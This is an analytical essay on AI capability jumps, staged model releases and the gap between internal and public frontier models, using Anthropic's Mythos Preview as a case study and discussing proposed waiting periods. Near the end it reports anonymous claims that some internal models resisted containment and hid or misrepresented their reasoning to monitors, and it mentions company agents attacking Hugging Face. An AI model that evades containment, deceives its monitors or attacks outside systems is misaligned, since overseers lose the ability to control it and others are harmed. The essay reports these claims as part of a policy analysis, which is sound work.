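A model's overall score can rise steadily while one of its skills goes abruptly from useless to dangerous. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) raised this possibility after comparing models of different sizes on many tasks. It called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones lack it, as *Emergence* (2025) describes. On tasks such as multi-digit arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian, small models did no better than chance, but scores rose quickly beyond a certain model size. *Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language Models* (2026) describes the worry that followed, from Ganguli and colleagues, that dangerous abilities might appear just as unpredictably.

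This design compares finished models that are often far apart in size. The GPT-3 family, for example, has no model between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters, so a skill found only in the largest could have developed gradually somewhere in that gap. If a company releases models this far apart, the public will still see a jump, but we can't tell from the experiment whether releasing more sizes would have removed it.

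Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the scoring rule often creates the jump. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises their case that exact-match scores jump while the probability the model gives to each correct token improves smoothly. For example, if an answer has 20 parts and the model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others, its chance of getting the whole answer right is p²⁰.

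| Success on each part | Success on all 20 |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

Anyone who tracks success on each part of a task can forecast the rise. Smooth progress on the parts is much less reassuring about harm, because all-or-nothing scoring is sometimes the right kind. A break-in that needs 20 correct steps fails if the hacker gets only 19 right. A model that goes from 90% to 99% success per step has improved modestly by the smooth measure, but it completes the 20-step attack about seven times as often.

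Later research moved from comparing finished models to tracking individual models during training. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an analysis of 34 models in which every model with more than one layer abruptly got better at using earlier text to predict later text, after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. A frontier model may train on more than 10 trillion tokens, so it passes this point in the first 0.05% of the run, long before anyone would consider releasing it.

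According to the review, performance on a hard task can also stay at chance until the model's loss, its average error in predicting the next token, falls below a particular value. Du and colleagues found such thresholds in 2024 even with smooth scoring rules, so Schaeffer's explanation doesn't cover every case. If a model reaches such a threshold late in a training run, it could gain a skill between two checkpoints a few days apart.

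A sudden gain in one skill would not be visible in a smooth loss curve. If the skill matters for one token in a million, and the model's loss on those tokens drops from 5 to 1, the average loss falls by 0.000004, which is far too little to see.

Researchers have not settled the dispute. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) notes another explanation, that larger models learn better from examples in the prompt and that instruction tuning, a form of post-training, improves how they follow the request. On that view, what looks like a new skill is partly a predictable improvement in taking the test. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports discontinuities in miniature models. The results of the 2026 study of multi-hop reasoning were consistent with abrupt transitions, but it covered too few model sizes to confirm them. Most of this work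 concerns pretraining and small or older models, so it does not show how individual skills change during the large reinforcement learning runs behind the releases of 2026.

### What a company could release in between

A company that has a much stronger model can release a weaker one first, such as an earlier checkpoint saved during training, a smaller model, or a distilled model trained on the stronger model's outputs. It could also limit how long a reasoning model thinks.

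OpenAI openly staged the release of GPT-2, starting with smaller versions. Releasing o1-preview, which OpenAI described as an early version of o1, also softened the step, since it scored 135.8 and the finished model 142.7. It is unclear whether OpenAI intended this or just wanted to get the product out sooner. Since then, smaller versions have mostly come out with the strongest model or after it. GPT-5 arrived on the same day as its mini and nano versions, and GPT-6 Sol followed Astra by 19 days. OpenAI delayed Astra, for several weeks according to Deutscher's *OpenAI starts rolling out its next-generation GPT-6 Astra model* (2026), and limited early access to it, but neither measure made the step in capability smaller.

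Releasing the smaller model first would not always split a jump into smaller steps. GPT-5 mini scored 4.1 points below GPT-5 and also below o3-pro, which was already public, so releasing it a month early would not have moved the frontier. The order matters only when the jump is larger than the gap between the small and large models. With a 13-point jump and a 4-point gap, releasing the small model first would turn one step into steps of 9 and 4.

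Checkpoints are more flexible, but they need more work before release. Pretraining usually ends with a phase of smaller and smaller adjustments, and a checkpoint from before that phase performs worse than it should. The company would have to run that phase separately for the checkpoint, post-train it and repeat the safety tests, using staff and chips that it wants for the next model. Distillation requires the stronger model to exist first, so the gap between internal and public models stays open while the company prepares and releases the weaker one.

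An intermediate release also shows competitors what is possible. DeepSeek's R1 came out 130 days after o1-preview and scored 3.9 points higher. DeepSeek may have been close anyway, but a company deciding whether to release its next big gain in stages has to consider that rivals could use the time between releases to catch up.

The weaker version may also give security teams little practice against the skill that matters most. In the 20-step example, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes about one attack in eight. Teams that prepared by counting only successful break-ins would be badly surprised by a successor that gets each step right 99% of the time, unless someone had also counted the individual steps that succeeded.

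## Case study: Claude Mythos Preview

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic made a large capability gain internally while releasing public models about once a month, and it published unusually detailed measurements of the gain. It had released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February. On 24 February, 19 days later, its staff started using an early version of a much stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April but gave access only to selected organisations, which were to use it to find and fix flaws in important software under its Project Glasswing programme.

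Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview reports that early signs in training pointed to very strong abilities. For the first time, Anthropic spent 24 hours checking a model's behaviour before letting staff use it widely, because it feared the model could damage the company's systems. Later tests found that Mythos Preview could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic withheld the model from the public largely for this reason.

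### The slope-ratio test

Anthropic measured the jump on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which it calls the Anthropic ECI. This version uses Epoch AI's method but adds many internal benchmarks, so scores on the two indexes are not directly comparable.

The test asks whether Anthropic's progress has sped up. Anthropic keeps only the models that set a new company record, picks one of the earlier ones as a split, and fits one straight line to the scores before the split and another to the scores after it. It then divides the slopes:

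slope ratio = points per year after the split / points per year before the split

A ratio of 1 means the pace of progress did not change, and a ratio of 2 means it doubled. Anthropic ran the test using each of the three models before Mythos Preview as the split point and got ratios from 1.86 to 4.3.

The range is wide mostly because the later line is based on so few models, only two if the split is at Opus 4.6. Suppose the old rate was 15 points a year and Mythos Preview added 6 points on top of that. Over the 61 days since Opus 4.6, the rate would be about 51 points a year, a ratio of 3.4. If the split is instead at Opus 4.5, from November 2025, the same 6 points are spread over 134 days, so the rate falls to about 31 points a year and the ratio to 2.1.

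Anthropic also had few benchmarks hard enough to measure Mythos Preview precisely. It reran the analysis without some benchmarks and models. To check whether every new model had looked like a break in the trend at the time, it refitted the index as it would have looked on earlier release dates. The upward bend remained, but its size varied a lot.

### How many months of progress the jump was worth

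*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, by an outside analyst, expresses the result as months of progress. With the split at Opus 4.6, Anthropic's rate of progress rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a factor of 4.28. Two months at the new rate therefore equal about 8.6 months at the old rate.

That estimate is probably too high. It uses the top of Anthropic's range, and a rate of 67.4 points a year would have produced a gain of about 11 points in 61 days. The same analyst read a gain of only about 8 points off Anthropic's chart, equal to six months of progress at the old rate.

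Anthropic published better figures with its next model, Opus 4.7. In those figures, the old trend was 13.6 points a year and Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it, or about five months ahead. Adding the two months that had passed gives roughly seven months of progress in two. People often confuse the months ahead of trend with the total months of progress, which makes the estimates seem further apart than they are.

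Mythos Preview was five months ahead of Anthropic's trend, but *How good is Mythos?* estimates that it was only one or two months ahead of the industry's. The paper, written about a month after the announcement, uses published benchmark results to estimate that the model would score 160.4 or 161.5 on Epoch AI's public index, depending on the benchmarks. Much of Anthropic's jump went into catching up, since Opus 4.6 had scored 155.0, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro scored 158.6 in March.

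Even that small lead may come from dating Mythos Preview by its announcement but every other model by its public release, as the analyst did. OpenAI had shown impressive results for o3 months before customers could use it, so dating o3 by its announcement would have made it look further ahead too.

Memorised answers could also explain some of the gain. Mythos Preview scored 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, although OpenAI had found serious flaws in at least 16.4% of its problems. The model must have passed more than half of the flawed problems, which is hard to do without having seen the answers when a test requires something the problem never mentions, such as a particular function name. Anthropic argued that memorisation was not the main explanation for the model's coding scores. The overall estimate doesn't depend much on this dispute, because it rose when the analyst replaced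 SWE-bench Verified with a better benchmark and fell by only 0.9 points when the analyst removed it without a replacement.

### What caused the jump, and whether it continued

Anthropic attributed the jump to advances by human researchers. It interviewed the people involved and concluded that the AI models available at the time had not helped significantly. It gave outside reviewers more information but would not publish the details, so the public mostly has to trust its account.

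The cause matters because AI that speeds up AI research could produce a series of growing jumps. Anthropic's staff reported that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI, but this came from an informal poll of 130 volunteers. Anthropic estimated that such a boost would less than double the overall pace of progress, because experiments also need computing power. Doubling the pace would take a boost about ten times as large. Ryan Greenblatt, who also estimated the doubling times of METR's horizons, calculated that a fourfold boost would raise the pace to 1.75 times normal, which is much closer to doubling. In any case, Mythos Preview could only have sped up work on later models, so it can't have caused its own jump.

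Zvi Mowshowitz gave a simpler explanation in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, that Mythos Preview was above the trend because it was bigger. Its price is consistent with that explanation. Anthropic later described $10 per million input tokens as less than half the price of Mythos Preview, which means Mythos Preview cost more than $20, over four times the $5 price of Opus 4.7. Price is only indirect evidence of size, and a bigger model may also have needed new research before Anthropic could train it well.

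The next models were a better test of whether progress was speeding up. Opus 4.7 was about 1 point above the old trend, within the usual error. On a common set of benchmarks, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 gives scores of 154.1 for Opus 4.7, 155.5 for Opus 4.8 and 158.3 for Mythos Preview. Neither Opus model set a company record, so neither changed the slope ratio.

Mythos 5 set the next record in June. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports a score of 161.3 for Mythos 5 and 158.9 for the best version of Mythos Preview in the same analysis. The gain of 2.4 points in 63 days almost exactly matches the old rate of 13.6 points a year. Anthropic concluded that the old trend line had moved up once and then continued at the same slope.

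Mythos Preview therefore looks much like the sudden 7-point rise in the staircase model, followed by ordinary growth. The error range for Mythos 5 is 157.3 to 165.4, so this one additional result can't rule out some acceleration. But Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 still describes the newest model's ability to speed up the company's research as in line with current trends.

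### Hacking skill

Mythos Preview was further ahead in hacking than in general capability. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one score and estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months. It estimated that GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released 16 days after Anthropic's announcement, was about three months ahead, with a range of 1 to 5 months.

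*How good is Mythos?* had reached a very different answer in May. It pooled the tests available then and put Mythos Preview less than a month ahead of the trend, with GPT-5.5 slightly further ahead. One of these tests was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, built by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all the steps, doing so in 3 of 10 attempts, but Opus 4.6 had already reached 28 steps in its best attempt. GPT-5.5 completed the attack in 2 of 10 attempts.

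Epoch AI explained most of the disagreement. Some testers had used an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which was about as good at hacking as GPT-5.5. The version Anthropic gave its partners in April was much stronger, and it completed a harder simulated attack in 3 of 10 attempts, which no other model had done. The best models were also already close to the top score on several older benchmarks. The analyst's strongest evidence was CyberGym, on which Mythos Preview beat GPT-5.5 by only 83.1% to 81.8%, but Epoch AI suspects that this benchmark leaves little room for improvement.

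Epoch AI's estimate is therefore the better one, though the bottom of its range is only three months. The Opus 4.6 result is still informative, because a model can be close to completing an attack yet almost never complete it. As in the earlier 20-step example, small gains on each step compound. Over 32 steps, increasing the success rate per step from 90% to 96% raises the share of completed attacks from about 3% to 27%.

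Anthropic's own tests show a similar pattern. The figures below are for models without safeguards. The Firefox test had some of the browser's normal defences switched off.

| Test | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: known flaws reproduced | 73.1% | 78.8% | 83.1% |
| ExploitBench: average score out of 16 | 3.7 | 5.5 | 9.9 |
| Firefox: at least partial control | 35.2% | 68.8% | 86.8% |
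| Firefox: complete working exploit | 1.2% | 8.8% | 70.8% |

Mythos Preview gained at least partial control of Firefox about 25% more often than Opus 4.8, but produced a complete exploit eight times as often. The CyberGym scores alone gave little reason to expect this.

It's less clear that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws. Organisations in Project Glasswing reported a much larger number of serious vulnerabilities that spring, but Anthropic was providing up to $100 million in free usage, so part of the increase may have come from people searching harder. The model found only one vulnerability, a minor one, in curl, a heavily checked piece of networking software, and curl's lead developer saw no evidence that it found more than earlier AI tools had. Epoch AI thought the model's main advantages in finding flaws were fewer false alarms and better judgment of which flaws were serious.

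### How Mythos Preview, Mythos 5 and Fable 5 are related

Anthropic never released Mythos Preview to the public, and Fable 5 is a different model. Fable 5 and Mythos 5, both launched on 9 June, share a new set of parameters and differ only in their safeguards. Anthropic told its partners to expect Mythos 5 to perform about as well as Mythos Preview, or somewhat better, for less than half the price.

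Mythos 5 replaced Mythos Preview for the partners. Anthropic released Fable 5 to everyone, with separate AI systems checking each request. If a request concerns hacking, biology or chemistry, or looks like an attempt to copy the model's abilities into a competing one, Opus 4.8 answers it instead. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. In the other sessions, Fable 5 performs essentially as well as Mythos 5.

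The public therefore got the general ability of Mythos Preview 63 days after its announcement and 105 days after Anthropic's staff started using an early version, but had it for only three days before the June withdrawal. The public did not get the hacking ability. Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 in cybersecurity because Opus 4.8 handles those tasks for it.

### Whether public releases hid the jump or absorbed it

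The table lists the outside estimate for Mythos Preview alongside Epoch AI's September scores. The estimate comes from an earlier version of the index, so it could be off by a point or more.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Who could use it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 February | Opus 4.6 | Everyone | 155.0 |
| 5 March | GPT-5.4 Pro | Everyone | 158.6 |
| 7 April | Mythos Preview | Selected partners | 160.4 to 161.5 (estimate) |
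| 16 April | Opus 4.7 | Everyone | 155.9 |
| 23 April | GPT-5.5 Pro | Everyone | 161.7 |
| 28 May | Opus 4.8 | Everyone | 157.7 |
| 9 June | Fable 5 | Everyone | 162.5 |

Critics of iterative deployment can point to Anthropic's models. The company's best public score rose by only 0.9 points in the 70 days from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7, or about 5 points a year. Anyone judging Anthropic by its public releases would have thought it was slowing down, just after it had made an unusually large gain. Its public score then rose 4.8 points in the 12 days between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, a gain that would take about four months at the industry's usual pace. This jump is weak evidence of how fast Anthropic's research was moving, since the company had already had a model of roughly Fable 5's ability for at least two months.

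Anthropic was open about the jump after it announced Mythos Preview. Axios reported in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026) that Anthropic's launch chart for Opus 4.7 included Mythos Preview. But during the 42 days before the announcement, an outsider could not have discovered the jump from benchmark scores or release dates.

For people who used the best public model from any company, Fable 5 was an improvement of only 0.8 points, because GPT-5.5 Pro had reached about the level of Mythos Preview 16 days after its announcement. Without GPT-5.5 Pro, the gain would have been 3.8 points over the standard GPT-5.5. If OpenAI had released nothing at all, it would have been 4.8 points over Opus 4.8. All three figures are well below the 13 points of a generation-scale jump.

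Anthropic's own intermediate releases helped too. Without Opus 4.7 and 4.8, its customers would have gone straight from Opus 4.6 to Fable 5, a step of 7.5 points, about as large as Anthropic's biggest since 2024. The company also used these releases to practise, and said it would apply what it learned from Opus 4.7's safeguards against hacking to a later, wider release of models like Mythos Preview. With safeguards on, Opus 4.7 could still reproduce 7.1% of the flaws in CyberGym, while Opus 4.8 could reproduce only 1.0%, even though Opus 4.8 was more capable at hacking. This roughly fits OpenAI's argument for iterative deployment, except that Anthropic already had the stronger model, as OpenAI did when it released GPT-2 in stages.

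Competition and frequent releases did not smooth out the jump in hacking skill. Anthropic restricted access to keep the new skills from the public, and has been loosening those restrictions one skill at a time. Since September, all users have been able to use Fable 5.1 to search source code for vulnerabilities, but Anthropic still reserves riskier work, such as developing exploits, for users it has vetted.

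Anthropic chose to withhold Mythos Preview, though its safety policy did not require it to. Another company with the same model might have released it in April. A release would have raised the public frontier's overall score by 2 or 3 points, an ordinary step for 2026. But Anthropic's customers would have gone from Opus 4.6, which exploited the Firefox flaws only twice in several hundred attempts, to a model that succeeded about seven times in ten.

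## Disclosures and reports about models kept inside the companies

Anthropic published the date its staff started using Mythos Preview, but companies rarely reveal that much about a model before its release. Outsiders have to reconstruct the history of the gap between internal and public models from evidence of very uneven quality. Few people can check the dates and scores that companies disclose. Outsiders can check a demonstrated result, such as a mathematical proof, but it shows what a model did once, not how good it generally is. Anonymous sources often provide the earliest news of a strong model but almost never provide numbers.

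### The gap up to the spring of 2026

OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. In between, it launched ChatGPT with GPT-3.5, so the public was getting used to that model while OpenAI was already working on its successor.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in January 2025 that the company had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet 9 to 12 months earlier. The gap between training and release was therefore two to five months if he meant the June 2024 version, or six to nine months if he meant the improved version released that October.

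| Model | What the interval covers | Length | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | Smallest version's release to full version's release | 9 months | Company disclosure |
| GPT-4, 2022–2023 | End of pretraining to release | 7 months | Company disclosure |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 2024 | Training to release | 2 to 9 months | Company disclosure, version unclear |
| GPT-4.5, 2024–2025 | Probable end of pretraining to release | 5 months | Outside estimate |
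| Mythos Preview, 2026 | First internal use to release of a comparable model | 3.5 months | Company disclosure |

The intervals start at different points, so their apparent shortening may not mean that the gap shrank. The GPT-4 interval includes all of the model's post-training, while the Mythos Preview interval starts when Anthropic's staff already had a usable early version, and would be longer if counted from the end of pretraining. Nothing here suggests that the gap was growing, though.

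The capability gap was much larger for GPT-4 than for Mythos Preview, because OpenAI was holding back a full generation-scale jump until the release. Mythos Preview was perhaps 4 or 5 points above the public frontier when Anthropic's staff started using it, and two OpenAI releases eliminated that lead by late April. In 2022, OpenAI had no rival close enough to eliminate its lead in the same way.

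Outsiders directly examined the companies' internal models once in this period, for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning. According to URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, a machine-made summary of the report, METR found none of them significantly more capable than the best publicly documented models as of 19 May.

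That date came 7 to 15 weeks after the assessment, so the finding limits the companies' lead to roughly three and a half months. It limits how long they kept models secret more than it limits the gap between internal and public models, because a company can document a model before releasing it. Anthropic documented Mythos Preview in April, but the public couldn't use anything like it until June. METR also had to take the companies' word that they had handed over their best models.

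### The mathematical results

In November 2026, an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased "research" version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years. An unreleased OpenAI model helped produce hundreds of other proofs that autumn. In *AI employees sound alarm*, an Axios report of 24 November, Mills (2026) cited both as signs of what the companies had not released.

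These proofs are the strongest evidence that the gap exists, since anyone with the training can check them without trusting the company that published them. They are much weaker evidence of its size. Measuring the gap would require testing a public model on the same problem, with the same mathematician and computing budget. A company can use far more computing power on one famous problem than any customer would pay for. The research version may also have been unusually good at mathematics, just as Mythos Preview was further ahead in hacking than in general.

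Still, the proof came from an internal model even though many mathematicians had access to strong public ones. The internal model probably had something to do with that.

### The Axios report

Mills based the report on more than two dozen unnamed sources familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They said that both companies had unreleased models "far more powerful" than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed the strongest could be released safely. According to the sources, the models had been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and some had hidden their reasoning or misrepresented it to the people monitoring them. They also said that staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and that some thought the companies should stop training new ones.

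All of this is anonymous testimony. The number of sources makes it unlikely that the story rests on a few unhappy employees, but none of them backed up "far more powerful" with a score, a date or a model name. People who talk to a reporter about safety are also probably more worried than their average colleague. The sources did not think the internal models had far surpassed human intellect in virtually every field, which sets a rough upper limit on their claim.

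In the replies Mills quoted, neither company disputed the central claim. OpenAI's spokesperson said new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that the company might slow down or hold back even at a cost, and that it had already delayed some pretraining.

Six days later, Anthropic confirmed part of the story. It had recently paused the general release of new frontier models and delayed the full internal deployment of one, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The stated purpose was to let safety and security measures keep up with development, as Eadicicco reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). So Anthropic had at least one frontier model that neither the public nor many of its own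 staff could use. OpenAI's nearest equivalent is GPT-6.1 Astra, which it held back in September. The company's customers waited at least 48 days for the next Astra model, GPT-6.2.

### How large the gap was in late 2026

Putting numbers on this requires knowing the speed of progress as well as the delay. METR had just studied that speed at Anthropic, as Lorica (2026) describes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. A small team spent 11 weeks reviewing internal performance data, computing records, staffing figures and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and fell to 1.4 when the team included other companies' models.

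The table shows what different delays would be worth at the old pace of 14 points a year and at double that pace.

| Age of the internal lead | Gap at 14 points a year | Gap at 28 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 2.3 | 4.7 |
| 3.5 months | 4.1 | 8.2 |
| 6 months | 7 | 14 |

If the delay was still about as long as it had been for Mythos Preview, the gap in November was about 4 to 8 points, or nearly 12 at the top of METR's range. At the pace Kinniment and colleagues measured, a lead of 3.5 months is roughly one doubling in task length. If the best public models complete 27-hour tasks half the time, the internal ones would complete equally often tasks that take a person about two working weeks, at five productive hours a day.

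This rough estimate assumes steady growth, and another sudden gain like Mythos Preview's would add to it. But it shows that "far more powerful" could be true without a secret generation-scale jump. The largest public step since GPT-4 was 6.6 points, so employees who used both models every day would find a gap of 8 points enormous.

The people best placed to give a better estimate aren't free to publish it. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers. METR also lacked unrestricted access to the unreleased models.

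### Why Patel expects the gap to widen

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, thinks the gap will grow unless someone forces it to close. He argues in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (2026) that part of this growth is automatic, because the same delay covers more capability when progress speeds up, as in the table above.

He also expects the delay to get longer, because releasing a model takes engineers' time away from building the next one. The company has to train classifiers that catch dangerous requests, design the product, secure the model on its cloud partners' computers, and deal with lawyers and the press. It also has to teach the model skills that customers want but its own AI researchers don't need, such as making slides.

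Releases may also become more unpopular. Patel says AI hasn't completely automated any white-collar jobs yet, but he thinks it will automate some in a year or two. If each release then threatens another group of workers, companies might decide that keeping a strong model internal causes less trouble. Releasing also becomes less rewarding for a company that expects to build superintelligence soon, because it stands to earn far more by getting there first than by selling slightly more of what it has now.

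The first part of this is hard to dispute if METR's finding of faster progress is right. The rest depends on how close the competition is. A company that stops releasing models loses its customers to rivals that continue, and it needs those customers' money to pay for chips. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei as writing that US frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". Anthropic had also just sold shares to the public, and its investors would notice if new models stopped. The incentives Patel describes would be strongest for a company with a long lead and plenty of cash, and no company clearly has both.

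AI may also shorten the release work, because writing classifiers and testing products are software tasks, where AI has been improving fastest.

The record has fit his prediction only since the summer, when both companies held models back. They gave safety as the reason, and nobody has shown that they were saving effort for the race. The effect on people outside the companies is the same whatever the reason.

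### Patel's 90-day rule

Patel proposes an industry-wide rule that no model may help build its successor until the public has had access to it for at least 90 days. He thinks this would give alignment researchers more to learn from, alert governments and the public earlier, and keep the leading company from pulling too far ahead.

Under Patel's proposal, a company could still take as long as it wanted to make a model safe before release, and it wouldn't have to release every model it trained. The public version could refuse to do frontier AI research, so that foreign rivals couldn't use it to catch up during the 90 days. For example, Anthropic could use Mythos for its own AI research only if Fable had also been released.

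At present, a company that holds back a strong model loses some sales but can still use it as its best research assistant. Patel's rule is attractive because a company that delayed would lose the research help too, which would give it a good reason to release the model.

### Amodei's waiting periods

Patel was amending a proposal that Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had published two days earlier. In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly that summer, mostly because AI was helping to build AI. He called for slower progress and argued that an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if companies used the time for alignment.

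The sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), outlines possible legislation. It would require companies to assess risks, submit to testing and audits, and give outside evaluators roughly the same access as an employee. It would also limit the speed of recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help make better AI models, and pace frontier development more generally.

*Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes the passage on the speed limit, which is a waiting period. For perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, a company could not use a frontier model "with significantly greater capabilities" to improve the capabilities of future models. A government agency could lengthen the period substantially. Meanwhile, Anthropic would voluntarily adopt a 14-day version, as an experiment, for each model that advances the frontier.

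These rules would have applied to Mythos Preview in very different ways if they had been in force in early 2026. This assumes that its training ended on 24 February, when Anthropic's staff started using the model.

| Rule | Earliest use of Mythos Preview to improve later models |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's 14 days | 10 March |
| Proposed law, 60 days | 25 April |
| Proposed law, 90 days | 25 May |
| Patel's 90 days in public | 7 September |

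The last date assumes that Fable 5, released on 9 June, counts as the public version. On a stricter reading, Anthropic could never have used Mythos Preview for this research, because it never released that exact model. The June withdrawal might have added another 19 days. Although both rules set the same number of days, Patel's is far more demanding because it starts counting at release, while Amodei's starts at the end of training.

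Under Amodei's version, a company that improves its internal model by a point or so every few weeks can claim that no single update has "significantly greater" capabilities, and the wait might never begin. A law would have to compare each model with the last one that had completed its waiting period, so that small gains would be counted together.

### How much time a wait would buy

During a 60-day wait, the company's researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only a little worse. If the new model would let them work 1.5 times as fast, then in 60 days with the old model they do what would have taken 40 days with the new one, so the wait sets them back 20 days. A 14-day wait would set them back less than five.

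The loss repeats with each new model, so the delays add up. Researchers at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, ran the proposal through their model of AI progress, generously assuming that the 60-to-90-day wait would start in January 2027 and cover every incremental improvement. In the model, the wait delayed the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months, as Lifland reported in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026). Anthropic's 14-day wait, kept up throughout, delayed the same milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively.

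Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, applied the same group's latest model to superintelligence instead. They estimated that a 60-day wait would delay it by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The two analyses agree well, but they share a model, so they count as one piece of evidence. Lifland also stresses that the group's figures are medians of very wide ranges.

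Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, had made a simpler calculation and was angrier about the result. He allowed for six more generations of Claude before Anthropic lost the ability to stop, and assumed no progress during each 14-day wait. The waits added up to only 84 days. Gould and Bostock's figure is less than half of that, mainly because research continues during the waits.

All of these numbers are far below the extra year or two in Amodei's September essay. They don't quite contradict the essay, since he called the 14 days a "first small step" and listed pacing the frontier as a separate principle. But Häggström has a point that Anthropic could immediately adopt the 60-day minimum Amodei thinks the law should require, and hasn't done so.

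Amodei called the six-week delay to Anthropic's next pretraining run "very substantial" in such a close race. According to The Straits Times, the company moved the start from November to January and used the time to find and fix over 18,000 security issues. Lifland's model suggests that this delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the rest of the research continues, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The six weeks may matter a lot to Anthropic's position against OpenAI, and to whether someone steals its models, but have little effect on when dangerous AI arrives.

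The critics disagree on what to do instead. Lifland welcomed the waiting periods and wanted longer ones, but his group's first choice is to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and negotiate a slowdown with China. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) supported several of the legal proposals but doubted the overall strategy of leading the race to set a good example, because the example also encourages others to race.

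### Which proposals would narrow the gap

A waiting period like Amodei's slows the internal frontier but doesn't change the release date. Suppose it cut growth from 28 points a year to 24. A lag of 3.5 months would then mean a gap of 7 points instead of 8.2, but the public wouldn't get anything sooner. There might be a small indirect benefit, because a company that can't use its new model for research for 60 days has some extra reason to sell it.

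Anthropic's measures probably widen the gap for now. Each month without a frontier release adds 1.2 to 2.3 points to the gap, and the 14-day wait is much too short to offset that. The pretraining delay will slow the internal frontier later, but post-training on existing base models can continue in the meantime.

Outside evaluators narrow a different gap, between what the company knows and what anyone else knows. This would have helped during the 42 days when nobody outside the company could have discovered Mythos Preview from public information. But evaluators can narrow this gap only as far as they have the right to publish, and at Anthropic in October that right didn't cover most of the best evidence.

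Only Patel's rule directly rewards earlier release, but it would mostly narrow the gap in general ability between internal and public models. Fable 5 routes requests about hacking and biology to a weaker model, and Patel accepts safeguards of this kind. If public versions also refused AI research requests, people outside the companies would get no experience with the capability that drives recursive self-improvement.

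### If a model really is unsafe

Patel responds to the objection that the best internal models are too dangerous to release. He argues that such models must then also be too dangerous to use for building their successors, since a company that doesn't trust a model with the public shouldn't trust it with the next model's code and training data. He adds that the problems a company must solve before releasing a model are a subset of those it must solve before letting the model do such work.

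That is right about models that humans can't control, which are mostly what Mills's sources described. An agent with access to a company's own systems can do damage without being released, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face. If the monitoring can't catch a model that hides its reasoning, the sensible course is neither to release the model nor to use it internally. Under Patel's rule, the model would sit unused until somebody fixed the problem.

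Patel's rule is wrong about misuse. A perfectly obedient model can still be dangerous to release, because it would obey criminals too. A model used only by a few thousand vetted employees doesn't need to resist a determined terrorist, but a public model has to withstand anyone who signs up. If Anthropic had released Mythos Preview in April with the safeguards it had then, it could have cut off access later, as it did with Fable 5 in June, but it couldn't have recalled the exploits people had already written. For a model like this, Patel's rule would either stop reasonably safe internal research or push the company towards an unsafe release.

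The push is a real danger, since the 90 days start only at release. A company in a close race would gain a week of research for every week it cut from its safety testing. One of Amodei's proposals would partly remedy this by letting the government block releases and internal deployments that present an unacceptable risk. Lifland supports that power but expects contested judgment calls, because nobody can yet measure these risks well enough to avoid such calls.

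## Evidence on whether society adapts between releases

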